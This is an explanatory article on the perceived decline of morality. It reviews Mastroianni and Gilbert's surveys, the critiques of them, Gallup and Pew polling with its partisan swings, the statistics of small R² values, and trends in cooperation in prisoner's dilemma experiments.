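# Illusory decline: why people believe morality and society are getting worse, and what that belief is worth as evidence

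## What counts as an illusory decline

An illusory decline is a decline that people report in something that has not in fact got worse. The best-known research concerns everyday morality, meaning how kind, honest and helpful ordinary people are to one another. In May 2026 the pollster Gallup asked about a thousand adults in the United States whether the country's moral values were getting better or worse, and 80 percent said worse, according to Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low*. People give much more positive answers when asked how others treat them. In 2024, 88 percent of adults worldwide said that others had treated them with respect the day before, which is among the highest levels on record, according to Gallup's *Tracking the World's Emotional Health*. Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* shows that the figure for 2025 was slightly higher than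 that for 2006.

A poll of Americans about "moral values" and a global poll about respect are not strictly comparable. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) makes a closer comparison using only American surveys. For 70 years, most respondents said that people were becoming less moral, yet their descriptions of how people behave in the present barely changed from one survey to the next. If people were growing less kind every year, those descriptions should have become worse.

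A perceived decline is a person's report that something is worse now than it used to be. To call the decline illusory, a researcher must identify what the person was judging and show that it has not got worse. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a critique of Mastroianni and Gilbert titled *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, describes an American born in 1940 who learned as a child that morality meant, among other things, going to church. Church membership fell from 75 to 50 percent between 1940 and 2020. If that person complains of moral decline, figures on how often strangers help each other do not prove the complaint wrong. Mastroianni and Gilbert's own surveys asked more specifically how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, whereas Gallup asks about "moral values" and leaves respondents to decide what those include.

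### Three kinds of data

Researchers have three sorts of evidence to work with, and a claim of illusion needs at least two of them.

A **retrospective comparison** is a survey question that asks people to compare the present with the past, such as "Compared to the past, are people today more or less friendly toward their neighbors?", which Mastroianni and Gilbert collected. The answers are natural evidence of a perceived decline because they show what people believe about a trend, but they are poor evidence about the trend itself. Respondents have to recall how friendly neighbours used to be, judge how friendly they are now, and compare the two, so an error in either judgment affects the answer. The question also does not specify a date, so a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old may have quite different pasts in mind.

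*Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, by Prati and Senik, offers direct evidence that how people feel now affects how they compare the present with the past. It used four long-running surveys from the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Germany, in which more than 60,000 adults answered questions about their current and past satisfaction with life. Happy people overstated how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people overstated how much theirs had worsened. On average, people understated their past happiness and so overstated how much their lives had improved. Errors in memory therefore do not always make the past seem better than it was, at least when people judge their own lives.

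Mastroianni and Gilbert pooled 177 American survey results comparing the present with the past, and found that the share of people reporting moral decline had no trend between 1949 and 2019. The blog post *Bad to worse?* (2026) objects that those results come from more than 70 different questions. Some concern people's willingness to help their neighbours compared with 25 years earlier, others the change in crime over the last eight years, and the statistical model did not account for which question produced each result. If pollsters in different decades favoured different wordings, pooling the results could hide a real change in opinion, so it is safer to follow one question at a time.

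In a **repeated rating**, researchers ask new samples the same question about the present in different years, such as "Were you treated with respect all day yesterday?" Respondents do not have to remember an earlier decade, because the researchers compare the answers afterwards. The series can show whether people's accounts of the present have changed. A flat series is weaker evidence that the present itself has stayed the same, since people may have changed what they mean by their answers. Mastroianni and Gilbert give the example of Los Angeles residents who call the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022. Those answers would not show that the number of cars had not grown.

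Something similar may have happened with happiness. Surveys have long found that Americans' ratings of their lives rose little while the country grew much richer, which economists call the Easterlin paradox. Prati and Senik, in *Is it possible to raise national happiness?*, argue that people keep reinterpreting the rating scale as their circumstances change. When they corrected for this by combining people's ratings of their current and past lives, they found that American well-being had risen substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. The same reinterpretation could presumably hide a fall in well-being too.

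Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of the questions in their collection concern specific acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in line, and that words like "stranger" and "line" did not change their meaning in ten years. This seems right for those questions, but less reassuring for questions about whether people are "helpful". Alexander points to a case that the reply does not cover. The share of Americans afraid to walk alone at night near their homes was 34 percent in the 1960s and is about 37 percent now, although by his figures the rate of violent crime is about two and a half times higher. He attributes this partly to many people moving to the suburbs, so respondents were describing different neighborhoods even though the words of the question had kept their meaning.

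An **external measure** is a record of behaviour or conditions that does not depend on anyone's impression of a trend, such as a count of victims or the result of an experiment. Interviewers can gather one by asking, "Within the past 12 months, have you been assaulted or mugged?", because the respondent reports an event and does not have to judge what people are like. Mastroianni and Gilbert group this question with their repeated ratings, and it is a borderline case because pollsters repeat it in the same way.

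Experiments depend less on opinion. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game that psychologists and economists have run since the 1950s, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each player gains more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Yuan and colleagues, whose analysis Mastroianni and Gilbert cite, pooled American experiments with games of this type from 1956 to 2017 and found that cooperation had increased. In an interview with Nautilus, Mastroianni put the rise at 10 percentage points. When he and Gilbert asked people what had happened to cooperation in the game, most believed it had fallen. This is an unusually clear example of an illusory decline because the respondents were judging the same thing that the experimenters had measured.

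External measures are narrow. Nobody recorded over the decades how often passengers gave up their seats, so researchers have to use a laboratory game as a proxy, and it is a good one only if people who cooperate in the game are also considerate outside it. Factors other than people's conduct also affect these measures. Alexander notes that the American incarceration rate is three to four times what it was in the 1960s. Crime could therefore hold steady while conduct grew worse, because more of the likely offenders were in prison.

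### Four possible cases

Whether a decline is real and whether people perceive it are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | People perceive a decline | People perceive no decline |
|---|---|---|
| **The decline is real** | A crime wave that residents notice | A fish stock whose former size people have forgotten |
| **There is no real decline** | Everyday morality, if Mastroianni and Gilbert are right | A river that has stayed clean and that people regard as clean |

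The bottom row also includes things that have improved, such as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma or a recovering forest that people nearby believe is dying. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) allows for mistakes about recovery as well as about loss. Many judgments will fall between the boxes. If someone notices a real but small decline and thinks it is enormous, it would be misleading to call this either an accurate perception or an illusion.

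The fish stock is an instance of shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation takes the conditions of its own youth as normal and so underestimates losses that build up over several generations. The review *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* includes a study of Italian fishers in which the youngest generation named over 80 percent fewer bottom-dwelling species as depleted than the oldest did. This suggests that the young have missed a real loss, but according to the review, an illusion of memory may also bias such comparisons. If the older fishers remember the sea of their youth as richer than it was, some of the gap is an illusory decline on their side. Interviews with both generations cannot distinguish these explanations without a separate record of the fish.

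Illusory declines are easier to find than real declines that went unnoticed. A researcher looking for illusory declines can begin with opinion polls, because people who hold the mistaken belief will report it when asked. Nobody reports a decline that everybody has missed, so these cases come to light only where somebody kept an external measure or where an older group still remembers what a younger one never saw. The number of known unnoticed declines is therefore a bad guide to how common they are.

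### Level, trend and forecast

People who say that society is in trouble may mean that things are bad (a level), that they are getting worse (a trend), or that they will keep getting worse (a forecast). The Roman historian Livy, whom Mastroianni and Gilbert quote, made all three claims in one passage. He described a long collapse of Roman morals that ended in an age when "we can neither bear our immoralities nor face the remedies needed to cure them".

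Gallup asks the same respondents about level and trend separately. They rate the present state of the country's moral values as excellent, good, only fair or poor, and then say whether moral values are getting better or getting worse. Gallup (2026) reports yearly results back to 2002, and in every poll between 64 and 83 percent of respondents said "getting worse". If those majorities had been right every year, one would expect ratings of the present to have fallen a long way by now. But 18 percent of Americans rated moral values as excellent or good in 2002, and 19 percent did so in 2025.

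That comparison makes the case for an illusion look stronger than it is, though, because it depends on the year in which it stops. In 2026 the share fell to 12 percent, and the share answering "poor" reached a record 56 percent. The "poor" share had been drifting upwards before that. It averages about 37 percent over the first five polls in the series and about 51 percent over the last five. *Bad to worse?* reports a clear downward trend in another repeated question, on how satisfied Americans are with the country's direction in morals and ethics. So Americans' ratings of the morals of the nation as a whole have become more negative, and not every repeated rating of morality has stayed flat.

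These ratings probably don't measure how people treat each other. Among Republicans, the share who called the country's moral values poor was 73 percent in 2024, 37 percent in 2025 after Donald Trump returned to office, and 54 percent in 2026. The conduct of ordinary Americans could not plausibly have changed enough in a year to halve the figure. Respondents seem to be at least partly rating the government of the day, so a researcher interested in everyday kindness would do better to use the question about respect.

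A claim about a trend also needs a starting date. In 2025, 38 percent of people worldwide told Gallup that they had worried a lot on the previous day. That is eight percentage points more than in 2006 but somewhat less than at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, so worry has risen since 2006 and fallen since the pandemic's peak. Repeated ratings like these do support some complaints about the modern world. But even someone who is right about the past twenty years needs a reason to think that whatever drove the trend will persist before predicting that people will worry more in 2030.

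Declinism is the general disposition to believe that a society or institution is in decline. The term describes the people who hold the belief, not the society they are judging, so a declinist may be right.

The tendency to see false declines matters most when somebody warns of a slow loss that the public has not noticed. A common reply is that people have always thought the world was getting worse and have usually been wrong. The evidence for this reply comes from declines that people reported but that did not happen, whereas the warning is about a real decline that people do not report. Whether the tendency counts against the warning depends on how much more often people report a decline when it is real than when it is not, and on whether people who are prone to see false losses can also overlook real ones.

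## The belief that morality is getting worse

Mastroianni and Gilbert pooled 177 American survey items from the archives of the main survey organisations, covering representative samples totalling 220,772 people. On 84 percent of the items, a majority said that morality had declined.

Mastroianni and Gilbert left out questions about practices whose morality Americans disagree on, such as going to church, and about particular groups, such as evangelicals. Some of the remaining questions were still vague or leading. One let respondents say either that the country's moral climate was going in the right direction or that it had "pretty seriously gotten off on the wrong track", neither of which fits well for someone who thinks little has changed.

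The evidence from other countries is more limited. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 58 survey items from 59 countries, with 354,120 respondents, and majorities reported decline on 86 percent of them. The broadest comparison comes from Pew Research Center surveys in 40 countries in 2002 and 2006. In every country, most people said that moral decline was at least a "moderately big problem", but the wording of the question presupposes a decline. Some of the foreign samples were also unrepresentative, and the latest foreign item dates from 2007. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the belief was widespread around the turn of the century, but weaker evidence about today.

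### How much decline people see

The archived polls rarely measured how much worse people thought morality had become, so a majority that reported a decline might have thought it was slight. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore ran their own studies in 2020, asking Americans to rate on a scale from 1 to 7 how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different dates.

In study 2a, 698 participants gave people an average rating of 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. In study 2b, 148 participants rated every second year from 2010 to 2020, and their average ratings fell from 4.66 to 4.28. In study 2c, 347 participants aged 18 to 69 gave average ratings of 5.20 for around the year they were born, 4.89 for around the year they turned 20, and 4.28 for 2020.

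The drop over a lifetime is nearly one point on a seven-point scale, which is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. The ratings for 2020 are still above 4, the middle of the scale, so these participants thought that people were fairly decent, though less so than in the past.

A later replication makes it less likely that the date of study 2a inflated its result. Most of the decline that people saw in that study came after 2010, and 2020 was the year of the pandemic and a bitter presidential election. Transparent Replications' *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* (2024) repeated the lifetime comparison with 533 new participants. Participants rated people today 0.73 points lower than people around the year they turned 20, and rated people around that year 0.31 points lower than people around the year they were born. The gaps in study 2c were 0.61 and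 0.31.

### Is it a considered belief?

Mastroianni and Gilbert give three reasons to think that poll respondents who complain about "people these days" mean what they say and are not just expressing a mood.

People report more decline when a question covers a longer period, as we would expect if they think morality has been slipping year after year. But this finding comes from only 45 of the archived items, which also differed in subject, and the length of the period explained only about a tenth of the variation between them. Study 2a is better evidence because the same people rated morality in 2000, 2010 and 2020, and their rating for 2010 fell between the other two.

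People also make exceptions to their belief in moral decline. When pollsters asked how the treatment of particular groups had changed, 59 percent of respondents said it had improved for African Americans, 51 percent for people with physical disabilities, and 50 percent for gay people. People who were only venting would have had no reason to report these improvements.

People still report a decline when they are paid to be accurate. Mastroianni writes on his blog, Experimental History, that he and Gilbert asked people how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma had changed and offered a bonus for a correct estimate. Participants still guessed that it had fallen by about 10 percentage points, when it had actually risen by roughly that much. If people were complaining about their contemporaries for show, the bonus should have led them to give more positive estimates. But the test covers only one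 narrow kind of conduct, and nobody has paid people to be accurate about neighbourliness in general, because there is no agreed answer to check their estimates against.

The belief may be poorly informed. Mastroianni remarks that hardly any of the half a million people in these surveys said they didn't know, although he thinks that was the right answer. In Gallup's May 2026 poll, only 2 percent had no opinion on whether moral values were getting better or worse.

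### Age and ideology

Older and younger participants in study 2c perceived moral decline at about the same yearly rate. Older participants reported more decline over their lifetimes, but they were also describing more years. A 65-year-old comparing the present with the time of her birth is covering 40 more years than a 25-year-old. When Mastroianni and Gilbert divided each person's reported decline by that person's age, the difference between old and young disappeared. The average participant was about 43 and reported a lifetime drop of 0.92 points, or roughly 0.02 points a year. Each extra year of age also added about 0.02 points to the reported total, as one would expect if everyone believed in the same yearly rate.

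If that explanation is right, age should make no difference when everybody judges the same span of years. This held in study 2a, where all participants compared 2020 with 2010 and 2000. It failed in study 5a, a later experiment with 283 people, where older participants reported more decline than younger ones over the same 15 years. In the replication, by contrast, age had no significant effect even on the total decline people reported over their lifetimes, which would imply that younger people saw a faster decline per year. The age effect is evidently unstable and does not look large. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 81 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said that moral values were getting worse, against 77 percent of those aged 55 and over.

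Ideology has a more consistent effect. Conservatives saw more decline than liberals in studies 2a and 2c and in the replication. In study 2a, each step along a five-option scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative" added 0.18 points of perceived decline, so the two ends of the scale differed by about 0.7 points. Liberals also saw a decline, averaging 0.35 points in study 2a and 0.76 points, over a lifetime, in the replication.

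### Who gets the blame

Average morality in a population can fall in two ways. Individuals can become worse over time, which Mastroianni and Gilbert call personal change, or worse people can replace good people who die, which they call interpersonal replacement. Complaints about "kids these days" are about replacement.

In study 3, 319 Americans rated people in general at 4.89 for 2005 and 4.35 for 2020, and also rated particular age groups. To measure personal change, Mastroianni and Gilbert took the 2020 rating of people aged 35 to 95 and subtracted the 2005 rating of the same people. To measure replacement, they took the 2020 rating of people aged 20 to 35, who had only recently become adults, and subtracted the 2005 rating of people aged 80 to 95, most of whom had since died.

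Participants who saw more personal change or more replacement also saw more overall decline. Each measure predicted the overall judgment when the other was held constant, and together they explained about 36 percent of the differences between participants. Mastroianni and Gilbert conclude that people attribute the decline both to individuals becoming less moral and to less moral generations replacing earlier ones.

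The measure of replacement is hard to interpret because it compares young adults with the very old. Suppose that every generation grows kinder with age in the same way. The young would always be less kind than the old people they replace, yet society would never change, because everybody in between would be improving. A participant could therefore rate the young low without thinking that their generation was any worse than earlier ones. On average, though, the ratings for personal change do not fit this explanation. In study 5a, participants said that people in general had become slightly less kind since 2005, but if the explanation were right, they should have said kinder. So the belief in decline is not just disapproval of the young.

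### Has the belief been constant since 1949?

Mastroianni and Gilbert say that Americans have been reporting moral decline "at the same rate" for as long as anyone has asked, which is a stronger claim than saying that most people have long believed in it. To test this, they fitted a straight line through the 177 results. The share reporting decline rose by 0.07 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

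The 95 percent confidence interval around that figure is wide, running from a fall of 0.11 points a year to a rise of 0.24. Over 70 years, that allows for anything between a fall of about 8 points and a rise of about 17. So even if the method is sound, the result rules out a huge change in opinion but not a moderate one. Mastroianni and Gilbert also report a Bayes factor of 0.04, meaning that the data were about 25 times more probable if there was no trend than if there was one. That factor depends on how large a trend the analyst expected if one existed.

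The method is also in doubt because the model does not account for which question produced each result. In *Bad to worse?*, the sociologist David Weakliem raises this objection and proposes giving each question its own baseline, so that the trend depends only on how answers to the same question changed. He could not do this himself because the data belong to the polling archives and are not public.

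Differences between poll questions can change the results by more than the disputed trend. Shortly before Mastroianni and Gilbert's paper appeared in June 2023, the pollster YouGov found that 57 percent of Americans thought moral values were weakening. About a month earlier, 83 percent had told Gallup that moral values were getting worse. Gallup offers only "better" and "worse" as answers and records "the same" only when a respondent volunteers it, which probably raises the figure. If two pollsters' results can differ by 26 points in the same season, a model that ignores wording could miss a shift of 10 or 15 points over several decades, or show one that didn't happen.

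Weakliem looked instead at two questions that pollsters had repeated often. One asked about satisfaction with the country's direction in morals and ethics, which fell. The other, from Gallup, asked whether moral values are getting better or worse. The answers to Gallup's question showed no clear trend, though he thought they were consistent with a shift toward more negative views after 2004. Gallup's later polls still fit that description. The share saying "worse" averaged about 69 percent over the four polls from 2002 to 2004 and about 75 percent in the polls since.

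Both series are fairly recent, and the largest change may have come earlier. Weakliem had previously compiled his own collection of polls and concluded that Americans' assessments grew more negative in the 1960s. Blendon, Benson and colleagues (1999), in *The 60s and the 90s*, followed two older questions that point the same way:

| Statement | 1952 | 1965 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in general do not lead lives as honest and moral as they used to | not asked | 52% | 71% |
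| Young people do not have as strong a sense of right and wrong as 50 years ago | 34% | 46% | 78% |

A rise of 19 points in 33 years, on a question about people in general, is much steeper than the upper limit of Mastroianni and Gilbert's interval. The item about young people probably fell outside their collection, because they excluded questions about particular groups, but strikingly, only a third of Americans agreed with it in 1952. However, each question has only two or three readings, and the last ones come from the second half of 1998, when President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky dominated the news and may have pushed the figures up.

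The claim of a constant rate looks doubtful. It is safer to conclude that most Americans have believed in moral decline since at least the mid-1960s, and that the majority was probably smaller at the start. Mastroianni and Gilbert trace the belief to lasting features of human attention and memory. Those could explain why a majority believes in decline in every decade, but not why more people believed in it in 1998 than in 1965. Something else must have changed as well, whether that was people's conduct, the news they received or the standards by which they judged.

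### Swings between the parties

The table gives the share of Americans who told Gallup that moral values were getting worse. That share changes slowly for the country as a whole but quickly among supporters of each party.

| Year of poll | President | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Trump | 66% | 68% | 68% |
| 2021 | Biden | 92% | 49% | 67% |
| 2023 | Biden | 97% | 73% | 83% |
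| 2025 | Trump | 39% | close to 87% | 66% |
| 2026 | Trump | 67% | 87% | 80% |

Between 2020 and 2021 the national figure moved by one point. Gallup's *Stable U.S. Moral Ratings Obscure Big Partisan Shifts* (2021) shows that Republicans had become much gloomier and Democrats much more hopeful, and the two shifts cancelled out. A stable national figure is therefore weak evidence that individuals' beliefs are stable. Swings this large seem fairly new. Gallup found no comparable shift in Republicans' ratings of the country's morals when Barack Obama took office in 2009, and no comparable improvement when Donald Trump replaced him in 2017.

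The fall among Republicans from 97 percent in 2023 to 39 percent in 2025 is far too large to be sampling error, even though each poll reaches only about a thousand adults. Like the swing in their "poor" ratings, it is also too fast to reflect a change in how ordinary people behave. Memories of the past do not fade and return with elections, so fading memories could not explain it either.

Respondents may sincerely believe that governments shape morals, rather than merely be grading the government. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 69 percent of Americans, and 76 percent of Republicans, thought that government policies had a significant effect on people's moral values. Someone with that view could conclude that a new president had begun to improve the country's morals. But that answer would be closer to a forecast about the new government than to a comparison of people's present and past behavior.

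Party loyalty cannot fully explain this pessimism, because it rose by 28 points among Republicans between 2025 and 2026, while the same president was in office. The national figure has also never dropped below 64 percent, whichever party held power. Politics seems to add a large component to a lasting belief in decline, and a single poll cannot separate the two.

In both 2012 and 2022, when Gallup asked people to name the most important moral problem in the country, the most common answer was how people treat one another. This supports Mastroianni's view that people who complain of moral decline are mostly thinking of everyday decency. But Gallup's *Views of State of Moral Values in U.S. at New Low* (2023) adds that Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to give this answer, and that Republicans named a lack of faith or religion about as often. Democrats and Republicans who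 agree that moral values are getting worse may therefore be worried about partly different things.

Politics seems to have some effect even on ratings of kindness, which do not mention the country or its values. When participants compared people today with people around the time of their own birth, each step towards the conservative end of the scale added 0.15 points of perceived decline in 2020, under Trump, and about twice as much in 2021 and in the 2024 replication, under Biden. These are online samples of a few hundred people each, so the difference could be partly chance, but it is in the same direction as Gallup's swings.

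### Differences between countries

The best recent international evidence is about how moral people think others are, not whether they think morality is changing. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which the Pew Research Center asked more than 30,000 adults to rate the morality and ethics of other people in their country. In nearly every country, more people called their compatriots good than bad. The United States was the only country where more people answered "bad" (53 percent) than "good" (47 percent). In Canada and Indonesia, 92 percent answered "good", according to Catholic World Report's *Pew report examines how people rate fellow citizens' morals* (2026).

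These results are consistent with the earlier finding that majorities in 40 countries regarded moral decline as a problem. A person can believe that most people are good and also that they used to be better, and participants in Mastroianni and Gilbert's studies answered this way. A high rating in the Pew survey therefore does not rule out a belief in decline among Canadians or Indonesians.

The reason Americans are so harsh is unclear. Evans and colleagues found little sign that they are simply quicker to condemn. Pew asked about nine kinds of behaviour, including abortion, gambling and drinking alcohol, and on most of them Americans fell in the middle of the 25 countries. Politics seems to play a part. The American survey took place in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, and 60 percent of Democrats rated their fellow citizens as bad, against 46 percent of Republicans.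 In more than half of the countries, people who did not support the governing party were especially likely to give a poor rating. But politics cannot explain the whole gap with Canada, since even Republicans, whose party was in power, were several times more likely than Canadians to call their compatriots bad.

Some of the gap may come from how Pew collected the answers. Canadians spoke to an interviewer by telephone, whereas Americans belonged to a standing panel that Pew surveys mostly online, and people tend to be more polite about others when they are talking to someone. This is unlikely to explain the whole 45-point gap. Pew had never asked Americans the question before, so nobody can tell whether their low opinion of one another is new.

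## Whether everyday kindness and honesty have fallen

Pollsters other than Pew have repeatedly asked people about everyday conduct, and Mastroianni and Gilbert collected the results in their study 4. People's reports of how they and others behave have barely changed since about 2000. There is much less evidence for earlier decades, and one of the few long-running survey measures, trust in other people, has fallen.

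### What pollsters have asked more than once

Study 4 covers 107 questions that pollsters asked 4,483,136 Americans between 1965 and 2020. Mastroianni and Gilbert included only questions about morality at the time of the survey that pollsters had asked at least twice, ten or more years apart, and most recently in 2010 or later. For each question, they fitted a straight line to the answers over time and calculated how much of the variation the survey year explained. The average was less than 0.3 percent, and the figure was below 1 percent for almost every question. In 33 samples from outside the United States, with 7,432,736 respondents, the average was below 0.2 percent.

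Mastroianni writes on Experimental History that some of the indicators rose a little and others fell a little, but "on average they went nowhere at all". By his account, then, the small changes did not add up to a decline, as they could have if nearly all of them had been in the same direction.

Some of the questions cover respondents' opinions of people in general, such as whether they mostly try to be helpful or mostly look out for themselves. Others cover what respondents have done or what has happened to them. When a reader complained that few of the questions measured behaviour, Mastroianni replied on Experimental History by listing those that did. Pollsters had asked people whether they had recently given blood, volunteered, offered their seat to a stranger, given food or money to a homeless person, or lent something valuable to someone they didn't know well. He reports no change over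 time on these questions either.

Mastroianni and Gilbert use questions like these to rule out a change in what words mean. Respondents may exaggerate their own good deeds, but that would hide a decline only if the exaggeration grew over time.

A more serious weakness is that people can do these things only when they have the opportunity. Someone who drives to work has no bus seat to give up. If fewer people now take the bus, an unchanged number of offered seats would mean that passengers had become more considerate. An unchanged rate of giving to homeless people could mean that passers-by had become less generous, if there are now more homeless people on the streets.

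### How far back the evidence goes

In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, Alexander objects that the evidence about conduct covers a much shorter period than the evidence about belief, which goes back to 1949. Among the questions he regards as objective indicators, he found only one series starting in the 1960s and three starting in the 1970s. Most of the rest cover roughly 2000 to 2015. He argues that people who miss the good old days rarely mean the year 2000, and that 15 years may be too short for anyone to notice a change.

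He is right that the study provides little evidence about the decades before 2000. But many people, including the participants in study 2a, say they have noticed a change since then. Surveys covering 2000 to 2015 or 2020 can test that belief, and they give it little support.

The four oldest series add little about the earlier period. The one from the 1960s is the question about walking alone at night, which is a poor guide to crime because people moved to the suburbs. Of the three from the 1970s, one is a similar question about crime and two are about trust. The long series therefore depend on words like "trust" and "afraid". Questions about specific acts are the least likely to have changed their meaning, but they come mostly from recent years, when meanings had little time to change anyway.

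Alexander also doubts that the questions could detect a real change. For some of them, respondents in 2002 and again in 2013 judged whether the treatment of Hispanics, gay people and African Americans had become better or worse "compared to the past". Gay people's position improved greatly between those years, and African Americans' position has improved greatly since the 1950s, yet Mastroianni and Gilbert report no overall change. Alexander concludes that either their method misses large improvements or declines elsewhere have cancelled them out.

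The wording of these questions offers a simpler explanation. They ask about a trend, so they are retrospective comparisons and do not belong in a collection of ratings of the present. If the treatment of gay people improved by the same amount every year, just as many respondents would answer "better" in 2002 as in 2013, and the series would be flat despite the improvement. It would also be flat during a steady decline. These questions should be excluded, but most of the analysis would remain intact, because Mastroianni and Gilbert describe the collection as mainly concerned with specific behaviour.

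### How a large change can look small

The year of a survey can explain very little of the variance in answers even when opinion has changed a great deal. Alexander noticed this in one of the series on trust. By his reading of a graph, the share of Americans who find other people trustworthy fell from about 45 percent to about 30 percent over some 50 years. Yet the R² listed for the series is only 0.008, meaning that the year explains 0.8 percent of the variance. He suspected that the statistic obscured a large effect, but said he was not sure he had understood it.

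A short calculation confirms his suspicion. Each answer counts as 1 if the respondent trusts other people and 0 if not. The calculation assumes that pollsters interview the same number of people every year and that the share who trust others falls in a straight line from 0.45 to 0.30.

- The average share over the whole period is 0.375, so the total variance of the answers is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234.
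- Values spread evenly over a range have a variance equal to the square of the range divided by 12. The variance due to the year is therefore 0.15² / 12, or about 0.0019.
- R² is the second figure divided by the first, which gives 0.008.

A third of the trusting people have gone, and the year explains less than 1 percent of the variance. This happens because some people trust others and some don't in any given year, and those differences between individuals are much larger than the change in the average. The same calculation for other steady changes gives these results:

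| Change in the share answering "yes" | Variance explained by the year |
|---|---|
| From 100 to 0 percent | 33% |
| From 45 to 30 percent | 0.8% |
| From 55 to 45 percent | 0.3% |
| From 52 to 48 percent | 0.05% |

Even if everybody trusted other people at the start and nobody did at the end, the year would explain only a third of the variance. So an average of just under 0.3 percent is compatible with a shift of nearly 10 percentage points on a typical yes-or-no question. Slow declines are especially hard to see in short series. If the share of people giving a particular answer fell as fast as trust has, it would drop by 4.5 points in 15 years, and the year would explain about 0.07 percent of the variance.

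Mastroianni and Gilbert's second test, which was Bayesian, has a similar problem. For each question, they estimated a range of plausible slopes and checked whether all of it lay within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, which they treated as practically no change. It did for every question but one. How strict this test is depends on the model's unit of time. If the slope is the change per year, answers could shift by nearly a tenth of a standard deviation every year, or nearly a full standard deviation in a decade, and still count as unchanged. If the model also measures time in standard deviations, any correlation weaker than 0.1, which is the same as an R² below 1 percent, counts as negligible. The fall in trust corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, so it would count as negligible in either case.

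So "negligible" is too strong for what these tests can establish. The size and direction of each answer's change, in percentage points, would be more informative.

Still, study 4 counts against a decline as steep as the one people describe. Participants in study 2a thought that people had become 0.52 points less kind between 2000 and 2020. If answers to such a question in any one year have a standard deviation of about one point, a steady fall of that size would make the year explain about 2 percent of the variance, roughly seven times the average in study 4. The tests could have missed a slower decline, but then most of the small changes should have been for the worse, and Mastroianni says they went both ways.

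Alexander softened his criticism soon afterwards in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 283*. He acknowledged that Mastroianni's blog had already addressed his main complaint, that many people mean more by morality than kindness and honesty. He wrote that most of his concerns would disappear if the paper had presented its results as about kindness and honesty in the current generation, but he did not return to the statistics.

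Beauchamp (2026), in *Everyone thinks America is in moral decline. Everyone is wrong*, accepts the paper's conclusion and argues that Americans have, if anything, improved. But he does not think the paper's method, asking people about their perceptions and behaviour, can prove it. He points out that moral declines do happen. Settlers in North America became more brutal and more racist after they introduced chattel slavery, and the abolitionists who said that slavery had made the country crueller were right. He wants more objective measures of conduct to rule out a decline today.

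### Falling trust

The fall in trust is the most worrying trend in study 4. Alexander calls it "precipitous and concerning" and says that trust as measured by the other question from the 1970s also fell, though by less.

In a reply to a reader under his post on Experimental History, Mastroianni agreed that people seem to trust institutions less than they used to, though perhaps only in the United States. He was less sure that trust in other people had fallen. The earliest surveys were "super noisy", he wrote, so the trend can look flat or like a huge decline depending on which year in the 1970s is chosen as the starting point. He thought any real fall was a few percentage points at most.

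Alexander's reading looks closer to the truth, because the estimate of a four-point fall is hard to reconcile with the R² of 0.8 percent. A steady fall of four points would have produced an R² of about 0.06 percent, and reaching 0.8 percent would take a fall of about 15 points. The fitted line also uses every year of the series, so it doesn't depend on which year from the 1970s someone picks, although unusually trusting samples in the early years could still tilt it.

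A decline in reported trust doesn't show that people have become less trustworthy. Respondents who say that others can't be trusted are judging millions of strangers, based on news and hearsay as well as personal dealings. Trust would probably fall if people cheated each other more often, but it could also fall if they only heard more about cheating.

People can be wrong about how honest others are. In the comments on Experimental History, a researcher who had run an honesty experiment in several countries said that people reliably expected their own nation to be less honest than others, which cannot be true of every nation. This mistake is about places rather than periods, but it involves the same kind of judgment.

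Alternatively, Americans may have lost trust in each other because they really were being treated worse. But study 4 found no rise in the share of people who reported being robbed or assaulted, and no fall in the share who reported being treated with respect. Most of those series began long after the 1970s, however, so they can't be used to judge whether trust had good reason to fall in the first decades. For that period, a better test is how Americans behaved when researchers gave them a chance to exploit a stranger.

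### Cooperation in experiments

*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan et al., 2022) pooled 511 studies from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants. The experiments used either the prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a pot that benefits the whole group. According to Mastroianni, the researchers expected to find that people had become more selfish.

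The rise in cooperation was slight. The odds that a player would cooperate grew by about 0.6 percent a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 0.9 percent). Since players cooperated about half of the time on average, this amounts to roughly 9 percentage points over 61 years (interval about 3 to 14 points). Here again, a noticeable change accounted for little of the variance, as the year explained only 2 percent of the differences between the results.

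Researchers had also changed how they ran the games, and this might have produced the rise. Later experiments used public goods games more often and included fewer men. They also less often let players talk to each other and more often allowed sanctions. Talking and sanctions both make people cooperate more. When the analysis adjusted for such differences, the yearly rise shrank only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.5 percent.

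The timing of the rise is less clear. One version of the analysis, which allowed the trend to bend, found that cooperation increased between 1968 and 1999 and did not change between 1999 and 2013. A version that allowed more bends found no statistically significant change in any single period. Shorter periods make a gradual rise harder to detect, so this does not overturn the overall result. If the rise ended around 1999, that would fit well with the flat survey answers since 2000.

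A second limitation is that about 93 percent of participants were students. A smaller and more privileged part of the population went to college in 1956 than in 2017, so the change may partly reflect who became a student. Samples of non-students cooperated about as much as the students did, which eases this concern, but there were only 34 such samples.

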